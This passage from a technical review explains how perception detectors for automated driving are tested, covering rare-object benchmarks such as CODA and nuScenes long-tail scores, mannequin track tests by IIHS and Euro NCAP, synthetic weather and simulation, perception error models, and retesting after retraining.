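The best search found about 12 times as many large vehicles as random selection did. The 1,268 tracks were about 3% of those available, so the archive held roughly 42,000. If 2.6% of those were large vehicles, there were about 1,100, and the best search found around 400, or slightly more than a third. Large size is also one of the easier kinds of rarity to notice, so the results are weak evidence of how well the search would find a person lying down.

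Developers want rare objects for training as well as testing. A detector trained mostly on machine-made labels had an average precision of 43.6 for large vehicles, and adding the tracks from the combined search raised it to 57.1. A team should therefore assign whole drives to training or testing before it searches, or most of the rare objects will probably end up in training.

### When the detector helps choose its own test

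If a search for rare objects uses the detector under test, the detector's measured miss rate can be too low or too high. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 encounters with unusual objects. Detectors A and B each miss 100 of them, including 50 that both miss, so each detector's true miss rate is 10%.

| Test objects | Number | A's miss rate | B's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unusual objects | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
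| Only objects that A reported | 900 | 0% | 5.6% |
| Only objects that A missed | 100 | 100% | 50% |

Waymo's rareness search resembles the middle row because it computes features only for boxes that the detector reported. Collecting a fleet's known failures resembles the last row. Testing on those failures shows whether a new version has fixed them, but it makes the detector that produced them look worse than an equally good competitor.

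CODA, a collection of unusual road objects from Huawei and several universities, shows how this can affect a public test. In Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, an object qualifies if it blocks or is about to block a possible path of the car, and either belongs to no common class or is an unusual example of one. To find such objects among the million scenes of the Chinese dataset ONCE, the researchers used a program that works in four steps:

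1. Remove the lidar points at ground level and group the others into separate objects.
2. Draw a box around each group in the camera image.
3. Delete boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings and plants.
4. Delete boxes that overlap an object in which a detector recognises a common class.

This left about 10% of the scenes. People checked them, kept 1,057 and added boxes for unusual objects the program had missed. The researchers chose another 443 scenes from KITTI and nuScenes by hand, starting from the existing labels. CODA has 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs and traffic cones.

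The fourth step removes many objects that detectors find easy. RetinaNet, a detector trained on the American dashcam collection BDD100K, had an average recall of 12.8% on all of CODA but 10.2% on the ONCE part. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their search program, but the ONCE scenes also come from different cities and cameras than the rest, which may explain some of it.

A tester can correct for a biased search by also checking a random sample of the images the search ranked low. Say testers find 300 wheelchair users among the top results, and the detector misses six of them, or 2%. They then check a random 1% of the remaining images and find four more, and the detector misses two of them. Those four represent about 400 people in the remaining images, and the two misses represent about 200. The estimated miss rate becomes (6 + 200) ÷ (300 + 400), or 29%. This estimate is extremely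 rough because it depends so heavily on four people, but the 2% is no longer credible.

### How to read the CODA scores

No ordinary detector exceeded an average recall of 12.8%, although the same RetinaNet reached 40.4% on its own dataset. Average recall is the share of labelled objects found, averaged over matching thresholds from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.95. The strictest thresholds require an almost perfect box, which a car doesn't need in order to brake.

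At the usual threshold of 0.5, RetinaNet found 23.2% of the objects, and the best detector found 25.2%. The detectors did much better on unusual examples of common classes, of which RetinaNet found 58.1%. More than 90% of the labelled objects belong to other classes, and most are cones, barriers and similar traffic equipment. The low totals are therefore largely due to objects that the detectors were not trained to report.

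Li and colleagues used recall because their labels cover only the unusual objects that could obstruct the car. A detector that also reported every ordinary car would get many apparent false positives and a poor average precision. But recall alone doesn't penalise a detector for reporting too much. RetinaNet produced 86 boxes per image in one version, against 21 for Cascade R-CNN. When each was allowed only ten boxes, the two detectors had nearly equal average recall, at 5.4% and 5.5%.

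The tests also included ORE, an open-world detector, which can report an object as "unknown". It had an average recall of 8.3% on all the unusual objects, compared with 6.8% for a similar ordinary detector. On objects from uncommon classes, ORE's average recall was only 3.4%. These scores are from 2022, and newer detectors may do much better.

### Long-tailed 3D detection from 2022 to 2026

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) introduced a test that scores rare nuScenes classes alongside common ones. Simply retraining existing detectors on all the classes gave an average precision of 0.1 for both children and pushchairs. The latest version of *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, brings the comparison up to 2026.

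The 18 scored classes fall into three groups by number of labelled objects: common (more than 50,000), medium (5,000 to 50,000) and rare (fewer than 5,000). The scores below are averages over the classes in each group.

| Detector | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (2021), lidar only | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| BEVFusion (2023) | 75.5 | 52.0 | 12.8 |
| FOMO-3D (2025) | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
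| CCF (2026) | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| Late fusion with Grounding DINO | 79.9 | 62.5 | 26.0 |
| Late fusion with Co-DINO | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

Ma and colleagues' late fusion method runs a lidar detector and a camera detector separately and combines their boxes. If the two disagree about an object's class, it keeps the position from the lidar and the class from the camera. This helps because a pushchair is only a few points in a lidar scan but easy to recognise in a photograph. CCF also uses both sensors and matches the best methods on common classes, but it scores only 9.2 on rare ones.

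Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, meaning it can search for any named object, but Ma and colleagues trained it on nuScenes, so its score doesn't show how well it finds a class from the name alone. When trained only on nuScenes images, Grounding DINO scored 29.8 for rare classes in the camera image, while Co-DINO, which has a fixed list of classes, scored 34.5.

Scores also vary greatly between the rare classes. The next table shows the box counts from the *data card nuScenes* and the scores of a retrained CenterPoint and the best late-fusion system.

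| Class | Labelled boxes | CenterPoint | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 81.2 | 89.2 |
| Debris | 3,016 | 1.1 | 11.4 |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Pushchair | 1,072 | 0.1 | 45.4 |
| Police officer | 727 | 1.3 | 16.1 |
| Personal mobility (such as scooters) | 395 | 0.1 | 42.3 |

Among the classes below adults in this table, debris has the most labels but the lowest late-fusion score, probably because it includes objects with little in common. Pushchairs look much more alike. The test has no separate class for wheelchair users. Beyond 30 metres, the late-fusion score falls to 1.5 for children and to zero for personal mobility.

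These figures are somewhat uncertain. The validation scenes are 150 of the 850 with public labels, so they would contain about 70 personal mobility boxes if the boxes were spread evenly, perhaps from only a few people. Ma and colleagues also used a validation set to adjust the confidence scores for each class, and they report results on the nuScenes validation scenes. If these are the same scenes, the results are somewhat too favourable. The steps that relied on this adjustment raised the rare-class score from 23.5 to 29.2.

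On Argoverse 2, which has more examples of its rare classes, CenterPoint scores 30.2 on those classes and late fusion scores 45.3. This suggests that more examples help, although the classes also differ.

### What hierarchical scoring forgives

A detector with a low average precision for children may still detect most of them but report them as adults, which is much less dangerous than missing them. Ma and colleagues therefore also calculate a hierarchical score, which groups related classes. At the first level, the score follows the ordinary rules. At the next, it ignores a box that reports a child where there is an adult or another kind of pedestrian, instead of counting it as a false positive. At the last level, it also ignores a box that reports a child where there is any other labelled object.

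Suppose a test contains ten children and 1,000 adults. The detector labels eight of the children correctly and two as adults, and it labels ten of the adults as children.

| | Precision for children | Recall for children |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 8 of 18, or 44% | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Hierarchical scoring | 8 of 8, or 100% | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Counting any report of a person | not calculated | 10 of 10, or 100% |

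Mistaking 1% of adults for children greatly lowers the ordinary precision when there are a hundred adults for every child, as in nuScenes. Hierarchical scoring corrects this, but as Ma and colleagues define it, the two children reported as adults still count as missed. They describe the score as giving partial credit for such reports, but the rule only stops false positives from counting against the detector. A tester who wants to know how many children the car failed to detect at all has to calculate the recall in the last row.

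The late-fusion system's score for children rises from 32.1 to 44.7 when the test ignores confusion with other pedestrians, and only to 44.9 when it ignores all confusion between classes. The remaining gap can come from children the detector missed, reported under another class, or reported with too little confidence.

Ma and colleagues report that CenterPoint finds 95.5% of all pedestrians, but almost all of them are adults, so recall for children could be much lower without changing this figure much. Late fusion has slightly lower recall than CenterPoint, at 83.2% versus 84.1% for objects that are at most 40% visible and 95.9% versus 96.2% for those at least 80% visible. It improves average precision by correcting classes and removing false positives. But it discards camera boxes that match no lidar box, so it can't recover a person the lidar detector missed, even if the camera detector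 found them.

### Scoring unknown obstacles

One way to test a detector on unknown objects is to hide the labels of some classes so that it doesn't learn them. *SalienDet* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar objects, treats cars and pedestrians in a nuScenes image collection as known and most other classes as unknown. This provides many test objects, but they include buses and bicycles, which are not typical of what a car will meet unexpectedly. The paper leaves out animals because there were so few, although a loose animal would be a much better example.

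A network's pretraining data may also include the hidden classes. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs often used for pretraining, includes buses and bicycles. A network pretrained on it can recognise a bus even if buses were never labelled in its driving data, so a high score doesn't show that the network would detect a new kind of object.

Other researchers have collected or created unusual scenes. Li and colleagues compare several such datasets with CODA.

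| Dataset | Scenes | Labelled objects | Source of the unusual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road anomaly dataset of Lis and co-authors | 60 | about 300 | real scenes |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found part | 375 | about 500 | small objects placed on the road |
| StreetHazards | 1,500 | about 1,500 | computer graphics |
| BDD-Anomaly | 361 | 4,476 | trains and motorcycles |

The Lost and Found recordings, which Fishyscapes reuses, come closest to the problem of a small object in the lane. Even if a detector found all 500 objects and each were an independent encounter, this would only show that its miss rate is below about 0.6%. BDD-Anomaly has more objects, but they belong to just two classes.

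Tests on these older datasets mostly score pixels instead of boxes. A program gives every pixel a number for how unusual it looks, and the tester compares these numbers with a labelled outline of the object. Large objects affect the score most. If a program finds every pixel of a mattress that covers 10,000 pixels and misses ten bricks of 100 pixels each, it has found 91% of the unusual pixels but only one of 11 objects. The tester should also count objects, and decide how much of each one the program must find for it to count.

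False alarms need a separate measurement, because no set of labels includes every solid object. If the recording car later drove through the spot where a detector reported a stationary obstacle and hit nothing, the report was false. This check needs no extra labels, but it covers only the car's own path and doesn't work for objects that moved away before the car arrived.

### Does the car need to know what the object is?

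Li and colleagues argue that detecting an obstacle matters more than naming it. A car should brake for a sofa even if its detector was never trained on sofas. On this view, developers could avoid much of the problem of rare object classes by detecting anything solid above the road surface without classifying it, for example by grouping lidar points.

Results from their search program for CODA give some support to this argument. They tested the program as a detector on the KITTI part of CODA, which they had chosen without it. At an IoU of 0.5, it found 44.9% of large objects, while Faster R-CNN, an ordinary camera detector, found 8.3%. At an IoU of 0.3, the figures were 63.9% and 28.8%. The program had the advantage of using lidar as well as the camera, and even at the lower threshold it missed more than a third of large objects.

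Class-free detection can also miss objects. Removing lidar points near the ground removes the road surface and harmless litter such as tin cans, but it could also remove part of a person lying down. The search program used a trained network to delete background, so it would also delete any object that the network misclassified as a plant or a wall.

An object's class can affect whether a car should brake for it. A plastic bag, for example, may return enough lidar points to look solid, but braking hard for it on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. If a car met ten drifting bags for every solid object in its lane, a system that braked for everything would make ten unnecessary stops for each necessary one. Raising the minimum size would remove some of these stops, but the system could then ignore a brick and still brake for a larger bag.

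An object's class also helps the planner predict how it will move. A child and a post at the kerb may be the same height, but only the child might run into the road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives the example of a detector that has no class for electric scooters and would generally report their riders as pedestrians. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers about 3 metres in two seconds, while a rider at 20 km/h covers about 11. A planner that also measures speed can correct much of this error once the rider is moving, but not while she is waiting at a crossing.

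Some wrong classes do no harm. The same paper describes an unfamiliar road sign that a network mistakes for another sign. If both require the car to stop, the mistake doesn't lead to dangerous behaviour. A tester can therefore sort the errors by their effect on the car:

| Real object | Report | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa in the lane | unknown obstacle | brakes correctly |
| Sofa in the lane | nothing | may hit it |
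| Plastic bag | unknown obstacle | may brake unnecessarily |
| Child at the kerb | adult | usually little difference |
| Child at the kerb | post | may not slow down |

Class-free recall is the right measure of whether the car detects an obstacle in its lane. For people beside the road, the tester also needs to measure how often the detector classifies them as people. Counting unnecessary stops separately prevents a system from scoring well by braking for everything.

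### Comparing groups of pedestrians

The same distinction matters when testers compare a detector's scores on different groups of people. The late-fusion detector scored 89.2 for adults and 32.1 for children, but it may not miss children more often, because the scores also fall when it detects a person and assigns the wrong class. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small child close to the camera can look like a tall adult farther away. In the official nuScenes benchmark, Caesar and colleagues combine adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class, so testers can't use the published scores to compare these groups.

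To compare miss rates between groups of people, a tester needs to know which group each person belongs to but should count any report of a person as a detection. Some datasets already include group labels. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes nuImages, a companion to nuScenes with 93,000 labelled images and roughly 165,600 labelled people in its training and validation sets. The nuImages labels distinguish adults, children and wheelchair users. The nuScenes classes don't record skin tone, so a tester would have to add labels for it.

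The rules for which people to include in a test can create or hide a difference in results between groups. On KITTI, for example, a minimum height of 25 pixels includes adults up to about 50 metres away but leaves out children 1.1 metres tall beyond about 31 metres, which makes the results for children look better than they should. Using the same distance limit in metres for both avoids this.

Skin tone is harder to label because annotators need to see enough of the person. The head of a pedestrian 25 pixels tall is about three pixels high. If annotators skip unclear cases, the comparison will mostly include people who are close and well lit, and it may miss a difference that appears only in the dark.

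Differences in surroundings can also produce a gap in miss rates between groups. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people by day and 10% at night, whatever their skin tone. If 10% of encounters with one group and 30% with another happen at night, the overall miss rates are 1.9% and 3.7%. Comparing the groups separately by day and at night would show that darkness causes the whole gap. The second group still faces the higher risk, but developers would need to improve night detection instead of adding daytime examples of that group.

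Smaller groups also make differences in miss rates harder to detect. If the true miss rates are 2% for adults and 4% for children, a tester needs about 1,140 independent encounters with each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each encounter produced 20 boxes, the 2,066 child boxes in nuScenes would come from about 100 children, and the detector would miss only about four of them. A test with so few children could easily show no significant difference even though the detector was twice as likely to miss a child as an adult.

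## Staging and simulating what the recordings lack

Searching an archive can't turn up a scene that no car has recorded. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reviewed eight pedestrian datasets published between 2010 and 2020. Three included rain, and none had pictures from a snowy day. A tester who needs pictures of a child in falling snow can stage the scene on a track, add snow to an existing picture, build the scene in a simulator, or generate it with a learned model.

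| Method | What the tester controls | Source of the labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track test | position, speed, clothing, light | measured positions | few kinds of object, and mannequins instead of people |
| Altered image | one added effect | the original image | the effect may not resemble real weather |
| Rendered scene | everything in the scene | the simulator | surfaces and sensors are approximations |
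| Generated scene | a description or a layout | the requested layout | the model may not follow the request |

### Mannequins on a test track

On a track, a moving platform carries a mannequin across the road while robots steer the car and hold its speed. Euro NCAP rates new cars for European consumers, and its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) allows the car to stray 5 centimetres to either side on a straight approach and the mannequin's speed to vary by 0.2 km/h. Testers can therefore repeat almost the same encounter, change one thing, and see whether the result changes.

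Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, used this method to study clothing. They carried out the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk, which started from either the near or the far side of the road. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

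- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

They tested each outfit with no street lighting, at 10 lux, and at the 20 lux that American authorities recommend for crosswalks. Two directions, four outfits and three light levels make 24 conditions, all with low beams. Two more, with black clothing and high beams, brought the total to 26. Each car had up to three runs per condition, but they stopped early if the first results agreed.

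The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of its runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed down on average before impact.

| Clothing and light | Honda | Mazda |
|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% |
| Black, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 53% to 62% |
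| Reflective strips, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 0% |

Strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but neither of these cars slowed down at all for the mannequin wearing them. The Subaru's only collision also happened in a trial with the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the outline of the body. Their measurements can't confirm this, because they recorded the car's movement and not the detector's output. The detector may have missed the mannequin, or reported it too late or with too little confidence for the car to brake. A manufacturer can find out which by repeating the test and recording the detector's output.

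Outsiders can measure the detector slightly more directly by timing the collision warning, which usually comes before the brakes act. Hsu did this with 11 cars and a mannequin that crossed the road, stood still or walked away from the car. Results at night with high beams resembled daytime results, but results with low beams varied much more. Hsu found no pattern common to all the cars, and the same car could react differently depending on the light and which way the mannequin faced.

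Road workers wear reflective strips on fluorescent fabric instead of black, so the IIHS result may not apply to them. Later tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, are more relevant because they used the clothing of roadside assistance crews. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Overall, cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in AAA's 2025 tests and none in 2019. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president concludes that some manufacturers need to adjust their systems.

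A track test can reveal a failure in a few runs, but it can't establish a low miss rate. Even if the Subaru's 53 runs were independent, its single collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 10%. Showing a collision rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs, or 500 hours at ten minutes per run, and the result would apply only to that mannequin in those clothes. Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for them, and recommend that test organisations vary the clothing.

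### What Euro NCAP and US rules test in 2026

Euro NCAP's frontal collision tests use five targets: an adult pedestrian, a child pedestrian, an adult cyclist, a motorcyclist and a car. For an adult walking out from the near side by day, the car approaches at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, on course to hit the mannequin with one of five points across the car's front, which gives up to 30 combinations. The manufacturer predicts the result of each, either by simulating it or by just stating what it expects, and the laboratory then checks five that Euro NCAP picks at random.

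The 2026 protocol also awards points for coping with harder conditions. Euro NCAP plans no track test for unusual appearance, other types of road user (such as someone on a powered standing scooter), rain, fog or low sun, and relies on the manufacturer's data from real driving instead. These conditions are also worth few points. A manufacturer that demonstrates good performance with varied appearance in all the pedestrian crossing scenarios earns 0.05 of the 5 points available for those scenarios, or 1%.

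Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes 13 track layouts with distracting objects near the pedestrian mannequin, including litter bins, lamp posts, parked bicycles and a dark SUV. Laboratories run these tests only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks for them. The tests check whether the detector can pick out the mannequin in a cluttered street, but the mannequin stays the same.

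American requirements concentrate on vehicles and pedestrians. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the federal braking standard, which NHTSA issued in 2024. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and detect them in daylight and darkness. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected one of the test scenarios, in which a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction.

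Manufacturers do not have to meet the standard yet. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, citing tests in which 2025 vehicle models struggled at high speed and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 (FenderBender, *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*). NHTSA has also postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings from the 2026 to the 2027 model year (Shepardson, 2025).

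These tests are for systems that assist a human driver, who is supposed to notice a loose horse or a ladder in the lane. A self-driving car has no such driver, so its developers have to stage tests with these obstacles themselves.

### Adding rain and fog to real images

A tester can also use software to add fog to a picture taken in clear weather, then run the detector on both versions. The detections should stay the same, because the fog does not change where anyone is. Engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Since the images need no labels, a program can repeat the test on millions of them.

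However, a pedestrian whom the detector misses in both versions doesn't count as a failure, since the output hasn't changed. The rule also becomes unreasonable once the fog is thick enough to hide the pedestrian completely. A tester who wants a miss rate still needs labels and has to decide how much fog the detector must work in.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, proposed a way to measure how much a detector tolerates. They increase the strength i of an effect from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% and record the first strength at which the detection changes. The score is the average over all n images:

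average first failure = (i₁ + i₂ + … + iₙ) ÷ n

They tested four detectors on 60 dashcam pictures and 40 everyday photographs, altered with seven effects. Faster R-CNN had the highest average, at 71.9%, followed by YOLOv11s at 43.5%, YOLOv5s at 43.0% and Detectron2 at 39.6%. Brightening never changed Faster R-CNN's detections, which accounts for more than a third of its lead over the two YOLO detectors.

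| Effect | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Brightening | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Darkening | 88.5% | 90.5% |

Faster R-CNN failed at an average fog strength of 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that it would become dangerous to rely on above that strength. But an average is a poor safety limit, because the detector fails on many images at much lower strengths. If the failure points followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about what they measured for Detectron2 in fog, the detector would fail on one image in six by a strength of 45%. A safe limit has to be based on the earliest failures, and 100 images include too few of these.

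The experiment also counted only the best-recognised object in each image, so an image can pass if the detector misses a pedestrian in the fog but still finds the car beside her. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge this simplification and point out that the software's effects do not always grow gradually. With snow, the confidence of all four detectors fell sharply at the first step and then recovered as the snow got heavier, which suggests a fault in the artificial snow.

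The results for darkness also look too good. The detectors kept working until the images were 90 to 95% dark, which Pettersen and Zhu take as evidence that the detectors can operate at night. In the IIHS tests, the Honda with its low beams on did not slow down for a mannequin in black on an unlit road. The two studies used different detectors, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a darkened daytime photograph keeps its even lighting and much of its detail, whereas a real night picture has camera noise, glare and a small area lit by headlights.

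To be useful for setting limits, an artificial effect has to correspond to a measurable amount of real weather. For fog, a standard physical model gives the brightness of each pixel as

t × clear brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness, where t = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74% of her contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. The software therefore needs the distance of every pixel, which it can estimate from lidar. If the detector also uses lidar, the tester has to alter the lidar scan too, or the detector will receive a foggy picture with a scan from a clear day.

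Software can also paste a missing object, such as a wheelchair user, into a real picture of an empty street. The background stays real, but the object may have the wrong shadow, sharpness or lighting. A detector might miss the pasted person because of these flaws, or find her because her edges stand out.

### Rendering a scene in a simulator

In a simulator, the tester builds the street and the people as three-dimensional models, and a program calculates what a camera would record. The program can label every object exactly, with no manual work, because the scene data includes each object's position. The tester can also run the same encounter at noon and at midnight with nothing else changed, which is impossible with ordinary recordings.

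Bernhard, in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, used a simulator to look for failures of the camera detector YOLOv5. He derived eight kinds of encounter between a car and a pedestrian from Euro NCAP's tests and varied details such as the weather, the time of day and the pedestrian's appearance. One of his search methods works roughly like this:

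1. Simulate a first set of scenes and record how close each comes to a collision.
2. Train a second, much faster model to predict this result from the settings of the scene.
3. Use its predictions to choose new scenes that are likely to fail.
4. Simulate those scenes, add the results to the data and repeat.

Bernhard compared such searches with random choice and with covering pairs of settings, using 1,000 simulated runs for each method, and reports that the searches find failures efficiently. Developers can use the results to identify which combinations of conditions to examine, but the share of failures isn't a miss rate, because the program deliberately looks for difficult scenes. He acknowledges that some questions about testing in simulation remain open.

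A simulator can reveal only failures whose causes it reproduces. If it models all clothing as dull fabric, tests in it can't show that reflective strips make a detector fail. Lidar is hard to simulate because the strength of each return depends on the material, the angle and the weather. For a detector that uses several sensors, the simulated camera, lidar and radar data must also be consistent with one another.

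The best way to measure the gap is to copy real recordings into the simulator and run the same software on both. Gaidon and co-authors did this in 2016 with Virtual KITTI, which recreates five KITTI recordings in a game engine. They concluded that software trained on real images behaved similarly on the originals and the copies, and then changed the weather in the copies to measure its effect. The similar behavior supports using a simulator for ordinary traffic like the traffic they copied. It is weaker evidence for rare objects and for the changed weather, which they had no matching real recordings to check against.

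### Generating a scene with a learned model

A driving world model is a network trained on recordings to generate new driving video. The tester gives it a text description, a starting picture or a layout of boxes and lane markings, and the model fills in the appearance. The tester doesn't have to build three-dimensional models of the objects in the scene, and the result can look more realistic than a rendered scene. NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* also describes a model that turns a simulator's output into more realistic video.

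A generative model gives the tester less control than a simulator does. If the layout includes a pedestrian beside a van and the model leaves her out, the detector will seem to miss her. The model may also unrealistically change her coat or her size from one frame to the next. Someone therefore has to inspect the failures before counting them, along with a sample of the successes, in case the model generated an easier scene than the tester requested.

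Developers of these models often check them by taking a detector trained on real images and running it on the generated video. If it finds cars where the layout placed them, the video follows the layout well enough for that detector to recognise them. This is useful evidence about the generator, but the check depends on the detector being reliable. When the detector misses an object, the check alone can't show whether the object was badly drawn or the detector has a weakness that would also matter on the road.

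Synthetic scenes are most doubtful for rare objects, which are the ones testers most need them for. A world model learns from recordings, and if those contain hardly any wheelchair users, it has little chance to learn how they look and move. Adding training data improves common scenes first, as it does for a detector. Other sources, such as web video, may teach the model what a llama looks like, but not necessarily how one looks at night through a particular car's cameras.

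### Checking that synthetic failures predict real ones

A detector can have the same miss rate on real and synthetic data but miss different objects in each. The table gives a hypothetical result for 1,000 real encounters and their synthetic copies.

| | Missed in reality | Found in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in the copy | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Found in the copy | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

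The miss rate is 5% on both the real and the synthetic scenes, but only 10 of the 50 synthetic misses also occur in reality. The chance of a real miss is 20% when the detector misses in the synthetic copy and about 4% (40 of 950) when it doesn't, so the synthetic scenes would help a tester decide what to stage on the track. They would be useless for proving that the detector is safe, since they don't reveal 40 of the 50 real misses.

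The tester can stage a sample of the scenes that nobody has recorded, chosen at random from both the synthetic scenes in which the detector failed and those in which it succeeded. Staging only the failures would show how many are false alarms, but not how many real failures the simulation missed. Each staged scene must also match its synthetic version in lighting, distance and clothing, or the comparison will mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the simulator.

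Euro NCAP uses a version of this procedure. When a manufacturer predicts results by simulation, the laboratory repeats randomly chosen cases on the track, normally three to five from the basic range of each scenario. Random choice prevents the manufacturer from preparing only the cases it knows will be checked. But if the predictions were wrong in a fifth of all cases, three random checks would find no error about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). A simulator checked only with an adult mannequin may also be wrong about a person in a wheelchair.

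### Training and testing on the same generator

Developers want to correct the failures they find by adding the synthetic scenes to the training data. Bernhard retrained YOLOv5 with images of its failures and reports a significant improvement. His further tests used four more kinds of simulated encounter, so they cannot show whether the detector became better at finding pedestrians in difficult conditions or learned how this simulator draws them. That would take a test on real images, or at least on images from unrelated software.

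Pettersen and Zhu's second experiment has the same difficulty. They tested four versions of a cone detector for a student racing team's driverless car. The original version averaged 83.9% over the seven effects. Training on artificial versions of the same seven conditions raised the average to 89.6% and the sun flare score from 65% to 92.5%. Adding real pictures of bad weather and light to the training data did not raise the average further. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that more training may bring diminishing returns, but the test may also measure familiarity with artificial effects more than the ability to cope with real weather.

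A world model can leak the detector's training data into a test even if the detector never trains on the model's output. If the world model was trained on the same recordings as the detector, its scenes may reproduce streets and vehicles from those recordings. A tester can reduce this risk by training the world model on separate drives, although that leaves it with fewer examples of rare objects.

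### Simulating the detector's mistakes

Some tests need the detector's mistakes but not its images. To find out whether the planner copes when a pedestrian disappears from the list for half a second, a tester can delete her from the list directly. A perception error model does this systematically. It takes the true positions of all objects in a simulation and returns what the car's perception would probably have reported. With W for the true scene, S for the sensors and P for the software that interprets them, the model is an approximation of both steps together:

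PEM(W) ≈ P(S(W))

The simulation doesn't have to render images or run the detector, so it needs only a fraction of the computing time. Developers fit the error model to recordings that have both labels and the detector's output. Piazzoni and co-authors did this for Apollo, an open-source driving system, using the nuScenes dataset. They grouped objects by their position around the car and by how much of each was hidden, because detectors make more errors on distant and partly hidden objects.

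The model also has to reproduce how errors follow one another. In the earlier example, a detector that misses 5% of frames was practically certain not to miss nine in a row if the misses were independent. If each miss is instead followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of nine in a row starting at a given frame is 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or 2.2%. An error model with the right miss rate but independent frames would almost never produce the long gaps that cause collisions. Piazzoni and co-authors therefore used hidden Markov models, in which the chance of an error depends on a state that carries over from one frame to the next.

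Since the tester controls the errors, they can make rare ones more frequent. Innes and Ramamoorthy did this to estimate the probability of rare collisions in emergency braking. Suppose a dangerous gap in the detections occurs in 1 encounter out of 100,000. The tester can make it occur in 1 out of 10 and give each resulting collision a weight of 1/10,000. If 40 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in a collision caused by such a gap, the estimated probability is 40/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 4 in a million. At the natural rate, it would take about 250,000 simulated encounters on average to produce one such collision.

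Sadeghi and co-authors looked for errors that barely lower the usual detection scores but make the planner fail, and found that they could construct them systematically in the CARLA simulator. Developers can learn from these errors which mistakes the planner can't tolerate, and therefore which ones they should test the detector for.

A perception error model can't reveal a new weakness in the detector, because it only reproduces errors that somebody has already measured or assumed. If the recordings behind it contain no wheelchair users, the model will probably give wheelchair users the same error rate as other pedestrians. Missing labels cause the same problem, because people who are neither labeled nor detected never enter the model's error statistics. The collision estimate above depends entirely on the figure of 1 in 100,000, which the simulation can't check.

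## Retesting after the training data or the model change

Test results apply only to the weights that were tested, and developers keep changing the weights. Koopman and Wagner (2016) argue that any correction to the training set, however small, requires complete revalidation with new data. If the limit is 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, a company that retrains every month would need 30,000 new encounters for each release, or 360,000 a year.

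### Why a small correction can affect everything

An engineer who changes the code for the windscreen wipers can usually show that the brakes don't use it. Retraining a detector adjusts all the weights together, so an engineer can't show in the same way that some of its behaviour is unaffected. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) cites the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything" for this problem.

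Retraining a network on the same data can change its results. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of a network trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starting weights. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images.

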